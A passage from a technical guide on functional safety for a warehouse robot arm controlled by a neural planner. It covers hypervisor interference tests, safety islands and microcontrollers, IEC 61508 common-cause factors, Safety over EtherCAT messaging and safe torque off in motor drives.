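The other machine was a small rover that drove along a corridor. Its safety partition read a lidar, limited the speed near obstacles and stopped the rover if one came too close. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. They also imitated a cyberattack by doubling the speeds that the neural network could request, and the safety partition reduced the speed near the walls.

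These experiments support using a hypervisor to contain bad commands. They are weaker evidence about interference from heavy computing, because both neural networks were tiny. The pendulum's network had 769 parameters, compared with 7 billion in OpenVLA. The rover's planner and monitor also shared the lidar, since the safety partition passed the lidar's distance readings to the neural network. If the lidar overestimated the distance to an obstacle, both would be wrong. Nesti and colleagues recommend adding a module to detect sensor faults but did not build one.

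### How to test for interference

An interference test measures how long the monitor takes to respond while everything else on the chip works as hard as it can. For the warehouse arm, the designer could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the configuration, including the hypervisor's settings, the core assignment, the clock speeds and the power mode. A result applies only to the configuration tested.
2. Measure the monitor's response time with the planner off, from a change at the sensor to a change at the stop output. An instrument outside the computer should do the timing.
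3. Repeat the measurement with the real planner at its highest rate.
4. Add programs that stress one shared part at a time, such as the cache, the memory or the GPU, and then several together.
5. Run the full load at the highest permitted temperature until the chip's temperature stops rising.
6. Cause faults on purpose. Crash Linux, hang the GPU, attempt forbidden writes and flood the channel between partitions. Each time, the monitor must keep working or the robot must stop.
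7. Add a margin to the longest response, use the result in the separation distance, and set a timer that stops the robot if the monitor exceeds it.

The stress programs should use a range of data sizes. Pradhan and colleagues found that the slowdown often peaked when the interfering program's data was about the size of the shared cache, then fell as the data grew, so a test with only the largest load would have missed the worst case. The test should also run the real planner, because a smaller network may not cause the same interference. On Orin, *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) found no interference between copies of ResNet18, which is too small to use up the GPU's resources.

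The measuring equipment can introduce its own errors. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) timed neural networks on an Orin Nano by recording electrical pulses from one of its pins. Slow runs produced pulses as long as the marker for the start of a recording, so the analysis treated them as markers and matched the wrong pairs, though the summary statistics looked normal. The researchers fixed this by making the marker much longer than any run.

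Testing can find long delays but can't prove that none remain. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks in an hour. If none is late, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate of late checks is below about three an hour, and only if the test conditions represent real use. The timer in step 7 is therefore essential, because it stops the robot when a check is late.

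Aviation has more detailed rules for this problem. AMC 20-193, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued in 2022, gives manufacturers an accepted way to certify aircraft software on processors with several cores. Applicants must identify the interference channels (the properties of the platform that let one program affect another) and verify the measures that limit each one. They must also show that the software's demands do not exceed the shared resources and that each program finishes in time.

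If the applicant has shown that the platform separates programs robustly in both resources and time, the applicant can test each program's timing separately. Otherwise, the applicant must test all the programs running together in the final configuration. Robot builders don't have to follow this rule, but the distinction is useful to them. The measurements above show how hard robust separation is on a chip whose GPU shares main memory, so a robot builder should test the whole system together and repeat the tests when a new planner changes the load.

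An assessor working to IEC 61508 will also want the hypervisor's safety manual, which states the conditions under which its supplier's claims hold. NVIDIA shares its application note on using IGX and Halos for safety only under a confidentiality agreement. The designer should obtain the note before choosing the module, because it may set conditions on the hardware or the planner.

### Faults that a hypervisor cannot contain

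A hypervisor can keep a crash in Linux from affecting the monitor's memory, but it doesn't filter out bad data. If sunlight washes out a camera image, both partitions receive the same useless image. If the monitor relies on the planner's estimate of the robot's speed, a wrong estimate can still arrive on time and uncorrupted.

Faults below the hypervisor, such as a drop in the supply voltage, a failed clock or a defect in the memory controller, can affect both partitions at once. On the earlier automotive platform, a single small processor started the chip and then managed all its power, so a failure there would not be confined to one partition. IGX Thor has monitors for clocks, voltage and temperature that can detect some of these faults, but detection protects a person only if something that still works then stops the robot.

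Services that support both partitions can also create a dependency between them. NVIDIA explains in the notes for a recent DriveOS release that the system's own services no longer have a dedicated core and instead use processor time that the guest partitions hand over. This frees a core for the guests, but it leaves open whether a hung Linux partition on Thor could deprive the monitor of a service it needs.

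The hypervisor is a source of common-cause failure for everything it separates. According to QNX's *Simplifying Safety in Robotics*, software manages the separation on IGX Thor. An error in that software could give Linux access to the monitor's memory or halt both partitions together. A configuration mistake could also give Linux that access, because the hypervisor would enforce its tables even if they assigned the same memory to both partitions.

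SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous failure every 114 years of continuous running. If a hypervisor hang left the arm moving, hangs alone would have to stay within that limit, which no practical test could demonstrate. The stop therefore has to work without the hypervisor. If the monitor permits motion by holding a wire at a fixed voltage, a frozen chip may keep holding it there. A timer outside the chip that expects a changing signal every few milliseconds will stop the arm if the chip freezes.

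## Choosing a safety island or a separate safety microcontroller

If the arm must stop when the hypervisor hangs, the monitor needs a processor that keeps running when the main one stops. The designer can use a safety island on the planner's chip, as in layout B, or a safety microcontroller, a small separate chip built for protective tasks. Both can run the monitor's logic dependably, but they don't improve the data it receives.

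### What a safety island contains

An island's processor cores usually run in lockstep, meaning that two cores execute the same instructions and a hardware comparator raises an error if their results differ. The pair acts as a single core for software, so it takes twice the circuitry and runs no faster. *SafeLS* (2023), which describes a lockstep version of an open processor design, explains that if both cores are in the same electrical state when a disturbance hits, they can make the same error, which the comparator cannot detect. Designers therefore usually run one core a few clock cycles behind the other. A voltage dip then affects the cores while they are executing different instructions, so their errors are likely to differ.

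Lockstep protects calculations but not stored data. Neutrons from space and alpha particles from a chip's packaging can flip a bit in memory. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* (2018) gives IEC 61508's figure for these errors as 1,000 per megabyte per billion hours. If every flipped bit were dangerous, one unprotected megabyte would reach the upper limit for SIL 2, 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. Error-corrected memory stores extra check bits, which let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two.

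The island also needs its own input and output connections, clocks and power supply, or a fault in the rest of the chip could stop it. NVIDIA claims all of these for the island on IGX Thor. It also claims a speed of up to 12,000 DMIPS, or roughly 12 billion simple instructions a second. *Does Drive AGX Thor supports user-programmable R-Cores*, a question by arqam.gadit on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes the island on the automotive version of Thor as lockstep Arm Cortex-R52 cores that run only NVIDIA's firmware. A reply tentatively agreed that users cannot program them. A robot builder should confirm that the island on the exact module they buy will run their own code.

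The island's speed limits what it can do. It can easily check a laser scanner that takes 1,000 readings 30 times a second, since that needs only 30,000 comparisons a second with a distance limit. YOLOv8n, the small detector tested earlier, needs roughly 9 billion arithmetic operations per image, and at ten images a second that is several times the island's capacity. Camera-based person detection therefore runs on the accelerator (the GPU or similar circuits that run neural networks), and the island receives only the results.

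### Health monitoring, plausibility checks and independent decisions

A robot's safety island can monitor the accelerator's health, check whether the accelerator's outputs are plausible, or make the safety decision using its own sensor. Product descriptions often use "monitoring" for all three, but these functions protect people to very different degrees.

Health monitoring looks for faults in the computing platform. According to NVIDIA, IGX Thor's hardware collects error signals from across the chip and passes them to the safety island and the safety microcontroller. The platform also tests itself for latent faults, which are defects that have not yet caused a wrong result. These checks can detect a hung GPU or corrupted memory, but a network running on a healthy GPU can miss a crouching worker without producing any error signal.

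A plausibility check examines the results themselves. For example, the island can stop the arm if a person one metre away disappears from the next set of detections, or if the planner requests a speed above a limit. This catches some perception errors that health monitoring misses. But if the network never detected a worker, the island receives consistent data showing an empty aisle.

A safety island may still depend on the main processor, as it does in the Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint, the forklift software described earlier. When the Safety Decision Maker runs on the island, the software that receives and combines camera events stays on the main processor, as does the bridge program that relays the island's decisions to the rest of the system. If the main processor hangs, the island loses both its inputs and its route to the forklift. By default, the receiver on the forklift's side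 declares a fault only after nearly a minute without heartbeat messages.

The same software has an optional mode that merges several cameras into one three-dimensional view. In this mode, events no longer identify their source camera, so declaring a camera invalid does not mark its events as untrusted. The island would then apply its rules correctly to data from a camera that another part of the system had declared invalid.

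The island's stop decision depends on the planner's perception unless the island uses its own sensor. In a modified layout B, the laser scanner connects directly to the island, which compares each reading with the protective distance and triggers the stop.

| Fault | Health monitoring | Plausibility check | Decision from the island's own scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hangs | Detects it | Detects it if the island expects fresh results | Does not depend on the GPU |
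| Detected person vanishes between images | Misses it | Detects it | Does not depend on the images |
| Low sun hides the worker from the start | Misses it | Misses it | Scanner can still detect the worker |
| Network does not recognise a crouching worker | Misses it | Misses it | Scanner detects a leg in its plane |
| Worker reaches into the arm's path above the scan plane | Misses it | Depends on the network | Misses it |
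| Whole chip loses power | Island stops too | Island stops too | Island stops too |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner makes one dangerous error per 100 hours. Accelerator faults cause 20 per cent of these errors, another 10 per cent produce visibly implausible outputs, and the other 70 per cent occur because the network fails to detect a person. Even perfect health monitoring and plausibility checks would miss that 70 per cent, leaving 0.007 errors per hour, or about one every six days of continuous running. An island with its own scanner that misses one person in 1,000 would leave 10⁻⁵ per hour, as in the earlier example with independent failures. This figure holds only if the scanner achieves that miss rate for the people whom the planner endangers, including those whom only the arm can reach.

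### What a separate microcontroller adds

A safety microcontroller can keep working when the planner's chip fails completely. According to NVIDIA's *MCU Device Types*, an earlier automotive platform used a companion chip from Infineon's AURIX family, which *SafeLS* gives as an example of commercial lockstep processors. IGX Orin, the generation before IGX Thor, also uses an Infineon microcontroller. NVIDIA's *Safety MCU* says that it is always on, directly controls the main chip's power and recovery pins and the signals that switch on the power supplies, and reads temperatures, voltages and currents.

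On the automotive version of Thor, the microcontroller monitors an error pin that the main chip toggles, according to NVIDIA's *MCU_FOH Integration Steps*. The toggling stops if the chip freezes, so this monitoring works like the external timer that a hypervisor needs. The microcontroller also exchanges regular messages with the safety island over a serial link and starts a failover when the island reports a critical error.

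For IGX Thor, NVIDIA supplies reference firmware for both the island and the microcontroller, and names Infineon, NXP and Texas Instruments as partners for safety microcontrollers and sensors. It lists both an island and a microcontroller for the larger T7000 board, but only the island for the T5000 module. A developer who planned to add a Renesas microcontroller to a T5000 wrote in a forum post, *Request for NVIDIA IGX T5000 Safety MCU Reference Design Files*, that they could not find the reference design mentioned in the module's design guide. A builder who wants a separate microcontroller with the bare module should plan for the work of adding one.

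Texas Instruments (2022) proposed a robot controller that needs no extra safety chip. One safety channel runs in the central compute processor and the other in the communication processor, which the robot needs anyway. This saves board space and component cost. It also puts the two channels on separate chips, which an island cannot do by itself. But the communication processor also handles the robot's messages, so its failure would disable both one safety channel and the communication link.

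A separate safety microcontroller on the same board as the accelerator still shares a lot with it. The table lists what a safety island and a separate microcontroller each share with the accelerator.

| Shared item | Island on the planner's chip | Microcontroller on the same board |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon and package | Shared | Separate |
| Board supply | Own power rail, but the same board feeds it | Same board, unless the designer adds another supply |
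| Heat | Same package and heat sink | Same enclosure |
| Reset | A reset or power loss of the whole chip can stop it | Can survive a reset of the main chip |
| Firmware supply | Same vendor and release as the accelerator's software | Often the same vendor |
| Input data | Shared, unless the island has its own sensor | Shared, unless it has its own sensor |

On the IGX Orin developer kit, the safety island and the separate safety microcontroller both run an operating system from Vector, according to NVIDIA's *Software Safety Components*. A third processor, which runs Linux, can reset the microcontroller and load new firmware into it. A fault in that processor could therefore disable the chip that is meant to keep working when the others fail. Vector's *On the Fast Track* (2025) announces a reference integration for the automotive Thor kit that also covers both the island and the companion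 microcontroller. A certified operating system is a strong defence against ordinary errors, but one undiscovered error in it could affect both chips.

The main chip and the safety microcontroller can also share the sensors that monitor the board. On NVIDIA's automotive platform, both can access one bus that carries voltage and temperature readings. If a faulty device blocks that bus, both may lose the readings at once. A designer can make the robot stop when the readings are lost.

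### How much credit IEC 61508 gives two channels on one chip

The standard does not assume that redundant channels on a single chip fail independently. Annex E of Part 2, in the 2010 edition, is binding and applies to integrated circuits with on-chip redundancy. The designer starts from a basic beta factor, commonly quoted as 33 per cent, and adjusts it using two lists in the annex, which IEC describes as measures that increase the factor and measures that decrease it. The designer should check the 33 per cent figure against the full text of the annex before using it in a calculation.

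The common-cause fraction for redundant channels on one chip is capped at 25 per cent. Analog Devices notes that this is high compared with the 1, 5 or 10 per cent in the tables for separate equipment. At 25 per cent, a second channel can cut the dangerous failure rate by at most a factor of four, compared with a factor of 50 at 2 per cent.

Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, argued that a fixed ceiling on β is unnecessary. His reasoning depends on the common-cause rate, βλ, where λ is the channel's failure rate. If a channel fails 400 times per billion hours, a β of 0.25 gives 100 joint failures per billion hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the SIL 3 limit. If it fails 200 times per billion hours, a β of 0.5 gives the same rate. Diagnostics that detect common-cause failures would allow a still higher β.

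The arithmetic is right, but it allots the safety function's entire failure allowance to the chip and leaves none for the sensor and the drives. Analog Devices suggests that a single chip may have to stay below 10 failures per billion hours. With β at 25 per cent, each channel's failure rate would then have to stay below 40 per billion hours.

Integration on one chip improves reliability and so reduces repairs, but two separate chips give better protection because they are less likely to fail together. Analog Devices compares two chips of 500,000 transistors, each with 70 predicted failures per billion hours, with one chip of a million transistors and 80 predicted failures. The single chip would break down over 40 per cent less often than the pair. If it contained two equal channels, each with half of its failures, both would fail together 10 times per billion hours at a β of 25 per cent.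 The separate chips, with a β of 5 per cent, would fail together about 3.5 times.

Annex E also fits robots poorly. According to Analog Devices, it seems to target lockstep microcontrollers and gives no guidance on independence between a circuit and its on-chip diagnostics, or between digital channels of different designs. Robot builders need guidance on both. NVIDIA advertises that a designer can pair different engines on Thor, such as the GPU with the main processor or the main processor with the safety island, so that the two share an integrity requirement. An assessor would have to interpret the annex to decide what β to assign to such a pair.

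In layout B, the annex can help score the island's two cores but, like the questionnaires, it does not cover failures that the planner and the island share.

The third edition of IEC 61508 moves this material into a new binding part, IEC 61508-2-1. According to exida, a functional safety consultancy, the 2010 edition had about 27 pages on semiconductors spread across its seven parts, while the new part has more than 100 pages and a new approach to analysing on-chip redundancy. The new part sorts semiconductors into classes 0, 1 and 2, and clarifies the restrictions on using standard, class 0 parts in safety systems. A designer who plans to claim two channels on one chip should ask now which method the assessor will apply.

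The new edition may also include explicit warnings about relying on a chip's internal diagnostics to find faults in the same chip, according to the German trade magazine Computer&AUTOMATION. Some assessors already insist on a watchdog and power supply monitor outside the chip, although Analog Devices points out that the 2010 edition does not require this. For a robot that works among people, adding an external watchdog takes less work than justifying its omission.

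### What the ratings on IGX Thor cover

For random hardware failures, NVIDIA describes its Thor chip as "compatible up to" SIL 2 and the chip's safety island as compatible up to SIL 3. For systematic failures, it claims a development process compatible up to SIL 3 for both. According to Analog Devices, two parallel chips with SIL 2 hardware and SIL 3 development can together support SIL 3, but two chips with SIL 2 development cannot, because the same design error can exist in both.

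Sources describe the safety rating differently. An earlier NVIDIA article described IGX Thor as "targeting" SIL 2, while the launch article calls the island "SIL 3 capable". All About Circuits, reporting on the launch, called it "certified". A buyer should check the supporting documents. NVIDIA lists an inspection report by TÜV Rheinland, a safety manual and an analysis of the chip's failure modes among the materials for IGX. It leaves final certification to the customer, who takes NVIDIA's inspection results to a certification body.

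A chip supplier usually does not know what machine its product will control, so its safety analysis rests on assumptions about the application. The robot's designer must confirm that those assumptions hold. For instance, if the supplier assumes in its safety manual that an outside chip will respond to the error pin within a stated time, a T5000 with no microcontroller does not meet the conditions for the supplier's safety claim.

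A chip's rating also doesn't cover the cameras, the builder's own code or the braking distance. The whole safety function can be rated no higher than its weakest part, so a function that runs on a SIL 3 island but has a SIL 2 scanner as its only sensor can reach SIL 2 at most.

### Choosing for layout B

For the warehouse arm, delay is seldom a reason to reject a separate chip. A 64-byte message takes about 50 microseconds over a serial link running at 10 megabits per second. Even if the microcontroller checks for messages only every 10 milliseconds, a person and a robot approaching each other at a combined 3.1 metres per second would move only 3 centimetres closer in that time. They would move almost a metre closer during the 0.3 seconds spent waiting for a camera detector.

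| Option | Added cost | Delay | Integrity claim | Main causes still shared with the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Island with the planner's cameras (layout B) | Mostly software | Waits for the accelerator's results | Limited by the camera data, whatever the island's rating | Cameras, accelerator, chip, power, heat |
| Island with its own scanner | Scanner, wiring | Scanner and braking dominate | Up to SIL 2 with a SIL 2 scanner | Chip, power, heat, firmware supplier |
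| Microcontroller with its own scanner | Scanner, second chip, board space, firmware | About the same | Up to SIL 2 with a SIL 2 scanner | Board, power, perhaps firmware supplier |
| Scanner with a separate safety controller (layout C) | Scanner, controller, more space | About the same | Up to SIL 2 with a SIL 2 scanner | Battery, base, developers |

The integrity claims hold only if the rest of each design meets the standard. Giving the island its own scanner is the largest improvement because it removes the cameras and the accelerator from the safety function. A designer who can afford only one change to layout B should therefore buy the scanner before the microcontroller. Adding the microcontroller next covers failures of the whole planner chip, which would also disable the island. If a full microcontroller is too expensive, an external watchdog that can trigger STO provides part of the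 same protection.

An island makes more sense when stopping safely takes computation. A simple controller can usually stop the warehouse arm by braking it and cutting motor power. A legged robot such as Digit has to sit down before its power is cut, which requires balance calculations many times a second. An island could run these calculations using its own motion sensors while a microcontroller outside the chip waits for a signal that the robot is down. If the signal does not arrive in time, the microcontroller cuts the power, so the designer must show that a fall is less dangerous than continued movement.

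## Sending safety messages over a shared bus

A stop order from a safety controller or microcontroller still has to reach the motor drives. The designer of the warehouse arm can run a separate stop wire to each drive, but every extra wire through a moving joint adds weight and eventually wears out. The designer can instead send the order over the bus that already carries the planner's commands. This is safe only if any bus fault that disrupts the safety messages also stops the robot.

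### Communication faults and their defences

IEC 61784-3 (IEC, 2024), a standard for safety messages on industrial networks, lists eight communication errors. *Time-Sensitive Networking to Improve the Performance of Distributed Functional Safety Systems* (Morato, Vitturi and colleagues, 2023) defines a model safety protocol, and the last column of the table gives the protocol's defences.

| Fault | Example on the warehouse arm | Defence |
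|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Interference from a motor flips bits in a message | Checksum, time limit |
| Loss | A loose connector drops a message | Sequence number, time limit |
| Repetition | A switch sends an old "clear to move" message again | Sequence number |
| Wrong order | An older message arrives after a newer one | Sequence number |
| Delay | A message waits behind camera images | Time limit |
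| Insertion | An extra message arrives from an unexpected device | Identifier |
| Wrong sender (masquerade) | A drive mistakes a planner message for a safety message | Checksum, identifier |
| Wrong address | The gripper's drive receives a message meant for the base | Identifier |

The sender calculates the checksum from the contents of the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message has changed on the way. Ethernet has its own checksum, but a faulty switch can corrupt a message in its memory and then calculate a correct Ethernet checksum for the corrupted copy. The switch does not recalculate the safety checksum, so the receiver can detect the corruption.

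### White and black channels

Designers can treat the communication link between two safety devices as a white channel or a black channel. For a white channel, they develop and validate every part of the link to IEC 61508, including its network chips and software. A black channel contains at least one part that was not developed and validated this way, so the devices at its two ends do all the safety checks.

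Peserico, Morato and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Safety Networks and Protocols in the Industrial Internet of Things Era*, give CANopen Safety as an example of the white-channel approach. The protocols in IEC 61784-3 all use black channels. Black channels suit a robot with a learned planner because developers can replace the planner's computer or a network switch without revalidating the whole link, though they still have to check that messages arrive in time.

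IEC 61508-2 covers both approaches in its clause on data communications, 7.4.11. According to iTeh Standards, the draft third edition keeps the clause and refers designers to IEC 61784-3 and to IEC 62280, a railway standard. The 2024 text of IEC 61784-3 already attributes the black channel to IEC 61508, although Gofore presents it as an addition to IEC 61508.

Dangerous communication failures count towards a safety function's maximum PFH. According to the EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Overview* (2019), IEC 61784-3 highly recommends that they contribute no more than 1 per cent of the maximum for the target SIL. That is 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour at SIL 2 and 10⁻⁹ at SIL 3, which leaves 99 per cent for the sensors, logic and drives.

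### How Safety over EtherCAT works

EtherCAT is a network for machine controls that runs on Ethernet hardware. Safety over EtherCAT, usually shortened to FSoE, places a small safety message inside the ordinary EtherCAT data. On the warehouse arm, the safety controller would be the FSoE master and each motor drive a slave. One connection works as follows:

1. At power-on, both ends start in a state called Reset, and the drive keeps its outputs in their safe state.
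2. The two ends exchange session numbers. The controller then sends a connection identifier, followed by settings that include the watchdog time, which is the longest either end may wait for the other. Beckhoff's *EL6900-FB User Manual* calls these steps the Session, Connection and Parameter states.
3. The connection enters the Data state, the only one in which the drive may leave its safe state. The controller sends a safety message and starts a watchdog timer.
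4. The drive checks the message and replies with a safety message of its own.
5. The controller checks the reply, and only then sends its next message.
6. If a checksum is wrong or a timer runs out, the connection returns to Reset. The drive goes to its safe state and, as Control Engineering's *Black-channel approach to functional safety* explains, the controller must establish the connection again.

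The shortest FSoE message is 6 bytes long. TechOverflow's *FSoE frame structure explained by examples* (2026) describes an 11-byte version that carries four bytes of safety data. It starts with a command byte, adds a two-byte checksum after each pair of data bytes, and ends with the two-byte connection identifier. Both ends count the messages and include the count in the checksum calculation, so the message has no separate field for the sequence number.

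Step 5 prevents a fault that a simple timer would miss. Suppose a controller sends a message every 10 milliseconds without waiting for replies, and a slowly growing queue in a switch delays each message slightly more than the last. The messages still arrive in order and about 10 milliseconds apart, but after a while they are two seconds old. An FSoE controller has only one message in transit to each drive at a time, so no such queue can form, and a round trip that takes too long makes the watchdog expire.

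The dependency inventory listed a flooded bus as a fault in which the drives hold the last command and the stop order never arrives. With FSoE, the drives move only while they keep receiving safety messages that permit it, so a bus failure stops them without a stop order. A single cable is therefore enough, because a break in it stops the robot. Even the planner's computer can pass the safety messages along, as part of the black channel. If it hangs, the messages cease and the drives stop.

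The ordinary watchdogs on EtherCAT devices don't offer the same protection. Beckhoff's *General notes for setting the watchdog* gives a default timeout of 100 milliseconds without new data, after which a terminal can switch its outputs to a preset state. The watchdog detects missing data, but not a message that arrives on time with the wrong contents.

The FSoE protocol has a claimed PFH below 10⁻⁹, even on a link that corrupts one bit in every 100. At that error rate, only about 41 per cent of 11-byte (88-bit) messages would arrive intact. The robot could hardly move, but the chance of a drive accepting a corrupted message would stay within the allowance.

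### When the planner floods the bus

The planner can produce more data than a network can carry. One uncompressed colour camera at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 images a second needs about 1.5 gigabits per second, more than a gigabit Ethernet link provides. Suppose the arm's safety messages cross such a link with a normal cycle of 10 milliseconds and a watchdog time of 50 milliseconds, and a software update makes the planner start streaming video.

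| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | The drive receives its last safety message on time |
| 10 ms | The next message is due but waits in a switch behind camera images |
| 50 ms | The drive's watchdog expires and the drive begins to stop the base |
| 450 ms | The base is at rest after 0.4 seconds of braking |

At 1.5 metres per second, the base travels 7.5 centimetres before it starts to brake and another 30 centimetres while braking. It stops whether or not anyone is near. If the cause persists, it will stop again soon after each restart.

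The designer must include the watchdog time in the separation distance. Peserico and colleagues calculate the worst-case response for a single faulty device as about two polling cycles plus the longest watchdog time, or 70 milliseconds here. But a flood is a common cause that can delay several connections. If the scanner also reports over the bus, the controller may wait 50 milliseconds for the scanner's overdue message, and the drive may then wait another 50 milliseconds for the controller's message. The designer should therefore allow at least 100 milliseconds. This allowance fits within the 0.2-second delay assumed in the earlier separation calculation only if the scanner and controller together need no more than 0.1 seconds.

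Morato and colleagues simulated a similar problem in a warehouse where one safety master communicated over Wi-Fi with four mobile robots and a safety barrier. They compared devices that transmitted whenever the radio channel was free with devices that transmitted in fixed time slots under Time-Sensitive Networking (TSN), a family of standards for scheduling network traffic. They then added five video streams of 5 megabits per second each. The table gives the share of safety polls that failed.

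| Method | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|
| No fixed slots | 0.0054% | 1.17% |
| Time slots | 0.00004% | 0.29% |

Each failed poll sends the whole system to its safe state. At 100 polling cycles a second, the system without time slots would stop about 19 times an hour before the video started, and more than once a second afterwards. Time slots helped, but congested video traffic still ran into the slots for safety messages. The video runs had a longer watchdog time, so the comparison probably understates the video's effect. A wired bus loses far fewer messages than Wi-Fi, but the mechanism is the same.

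In the simulation, the slowest transition to the safe state took 1.07 seconds with video running, although the calculated maximum was 0.3 seconds. A watchdog inside each robot should cap the delay regardless of network conditions. A designer should confirm this on the real machine by flooding the bus and timing the stop at the drive.

### Nuisance stops and longer time limits

If a robot stops many times a shift with nobody nearby, its operator will want the watchdog time raised, which in FSoE means changing one setting. Peserico and colleagues describe the choice of watchdog time as a trade-off, because a short watchdog treats a briefly delayed device as faulty, while a long one slows the response to a real fault.

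They used a timeout of 250 milliseconds in their own tests. If a technician raised the timeouts on both of the arm's connections from 50 to 250 milliseconds, the worst-case response would grow by 400 milliseconds. The robot and a walking person, closing at 3.1 metres per second, would cover another 1.24 metres in that time, so the protective distance would have to grow from 2.68 to 3.92 metres. If the distance stays at 2.68 metres, the nuisance stops end and every message still passes its checks, but the robot may reach a worker before it stops.

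The EtherCAT Technology Group, which maintains the protocol, is drafting *Safety over EtherCAT Protocol Enhancements* (2026). The main change is a new chapter on the maximum watchdog time. The draft is open for comment until 10 August, so designers should check the final version before choosing a value.

Repairing the network is safer than relaxing the limit, and Peserico and colleagues show that it can work. They ran FSoE over Wi-Fi between a PC and a single-board computer in a laboratory with uncontrolled interference, and lost 25 of 7.8 million messages. They then added a small program beneath the safety protocol that resent a missing message before the watchdog expired, and lost none of 7.7 million. The average polling time hardly changed. Because the program was part of the black channel, they did not have to modify FSoE.

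Their other remedy was TCP, the standard internet method for reliable delivery, which lost only one message. But one exchange took 225 milliseconds, a delay that a count of lost messages would not show. It raised the calculated worst-case response from 293 to 475 milliseconds.

A robot that reconnects automatically after every nuisance stop may lose its claimed safety integrity level as well as working time. Peserico and colleagues state that SIL 3 allows an FSoE connection to restart at most once every five hours. Their first test, in a quieter laboratory, failed this condition because it needed ten restarts in that time.

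On the warehouse arm, the simplest remedy is to give the cameras their own cable. If they must share a cable with the safety messages, the designer can reserve time or bandwidth for those messages. The watchdog time should be stored in the safety configuration, with restricted access, so that anyone who changes it must also recalculate the separation distance.

### Intact messages with false contents

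FSoE can verify that a message came from the right device, unchanged and on time, but not that the reading in it is true. If a pallet knocks the arm's laser scanner out of alignment, the scanner may report an empty aisle while a worker stands in it. The controller lets the robot keep driving because the message has a correct checksum, a fresh sequence number and the right identifier.

Software can also send stale data in fresh messages. Suppose a developer installs FSoE on the planner's Linux computer to send the output of a learned person detector. If the detector hangs after reporting "nobody present" but the communication program keeps running, the program can send that old output indefinitely with new sequence numbers. To prevent this, the developer can attach a counter or time stamp to each reading at the sensor and have the safety controller check it.

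IEC warns in the same standard that putting a safety protocol in an ordinary device does not make it a safety device. The EtherCAT Technology Group's *Safety over EtherCAT Specification* says FSoE is certified up to SIL 3, but each device's implementation must meet its own safety target. FSoE devices typically have two controllers that both run the safety protocol and share one network interface. The second controller protects against a processor fault but not against a false reading.

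These defences also assume accidental faults. An attacker with access to the bus could calculate a valid checksum for a false message. Peserico and colleagues note that most functional safety protocols have no built-in security and depend on the surrounding network for it. IEC 61784-3 leaves security to a separate series, IEC 62443. The risk is greater when the planner's computer carries the safety messages and also has an internet connection.

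### Camera streams over Ethernet

FSoE suits small messages, such as a permission to move or a speed limit. Its checksums would double the size of a 6.2-megabyte camera image, so cameras need another method.

NVIDIA's Holoscan Sensor Bridge connects cameras and other sensors to the IGX module over Ethernet. NVIDIA claims an end-to-end safety protocol to IEC 61508 SIL 2, watermarking, and support for testing the cameras. The link also uses MACsec, an Ethernet security standard that authenticates devices and encrypts their traffic. This addresses deliberate interference, which FSoE does not cover.

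The launch article gives no failure rate for the protocol. A designer should ask for one and compare it with the 10⁻⁸ per hour that the 1 per cent share allows at SIL 2. They should also ask where the protection starts. If the bridge adds the first checksum, an image corrupted between the image sensor and the bridge gets a valid checksum. A watermark that the camera adds and changes with each image could reveal a repeated frame, which the image-quality checks described earlier may miss.

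In layout B, such a link would deal with corrupted, lost and late images, but the planner and the monitor would still share the camera.

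## Removing motor power and applying brakes independently of the planner

If safety messages stop arriving on the warehouse arm's bus, each motor drive has to stop its motor even if the planner keeps sending commands. Safe torque off (STO) makes this possible by cutting power to the circuits that switch the motor current, a cutoff that planner software does not control. But without torque, a raised arm can fall and a moving base keeps rolling. STO also takes effect only when something triggers it.

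### How a drive makes torque and how STO prevents it

The motors in most robot joints turn continuously only while the currents in their three windings change in the right order. The drive uses six power transistors, two for each winding, to create this pattern from a steady supply. A processor in the drive calculates when each transistor should switch and signals six gate drivers, small circuits that turn the transistors on and off. The planner's commands reach the motor only through this processor.

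IEC 61800-5-2, the functional safety standard for motor drives, specifies safe torque off (STO) among other safety functions. Texas Instruments' *TUEV-Assessed Safe Torque Off (STO) Reference Design for Industrial Drives (IEC 61800-5-2)* shows one way to build STO. Each gate driver needs a 3.3-volt supply on the side that receives the switching signals and a separate supply on the side that operates the transistor. The drive has two hardwired inputs, both at 24 volts while motion is allowed. If the voltage at one input drops, an electronic switch disconnects the 3.3-volt supply. A voltage drop at the other input disconnects the transistor-side supply in the same way. Losing either supply turns off all six transistors.

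While Safe Torque Off (STO) is active, the motor produces no torque, even if the planner keeps commanding full speed and the drive's processor keeps sending switching signals. A switching signal that stays high could feed current backwards into an unpowered gate driver, so two redundant transistors connect the 3.3-volt line to ground while STO is active.

Short circuits in a drive's power transistors or their gate drivers can jerk the motor even during Safe Torque Off (STO), according to *Calculation of the jerk*, a section of a drive manual. A permanent-magnet motor turns by at most 180 degrees divided by its number of magnetic pole pairs. With four pole pairs and a 100:1 gearbox, the joint turns by up to 0.45 degrees, which moves the end of a one-metre arm by up to about 8 millimetres. That could hurt a technician whose finger is between the gripper and a shelf, though it hardly matters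 in an open aisle.

### Test pulses and STO ratings

If one STO path sticks in the "motion allowed" state, the motor still runs normally and nobody notices. The safety controller therefore drops each input to zero for up to a millisecond at a time. A filter keeps these short dips from stopping the motor. A microcontroller in the drive checks the signal ahead of the filter, and if it detects no dip for more than 4 milliseconds, it treats the input circuit as stuck and turns off both supplies.

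The microcontroller also turns off each supply switch for 200 microseconds to check that it responds, while capacitors keep the gate drivers powered. These tests run at least ten times a second, so a second independent fault has very little time to occur before the drive stops. Faults that disable both paths at once are the greater concern. In Texas Instruments' table of drive states, the motor keeps running if both paths are stuck, even when both inputs signal a stop.

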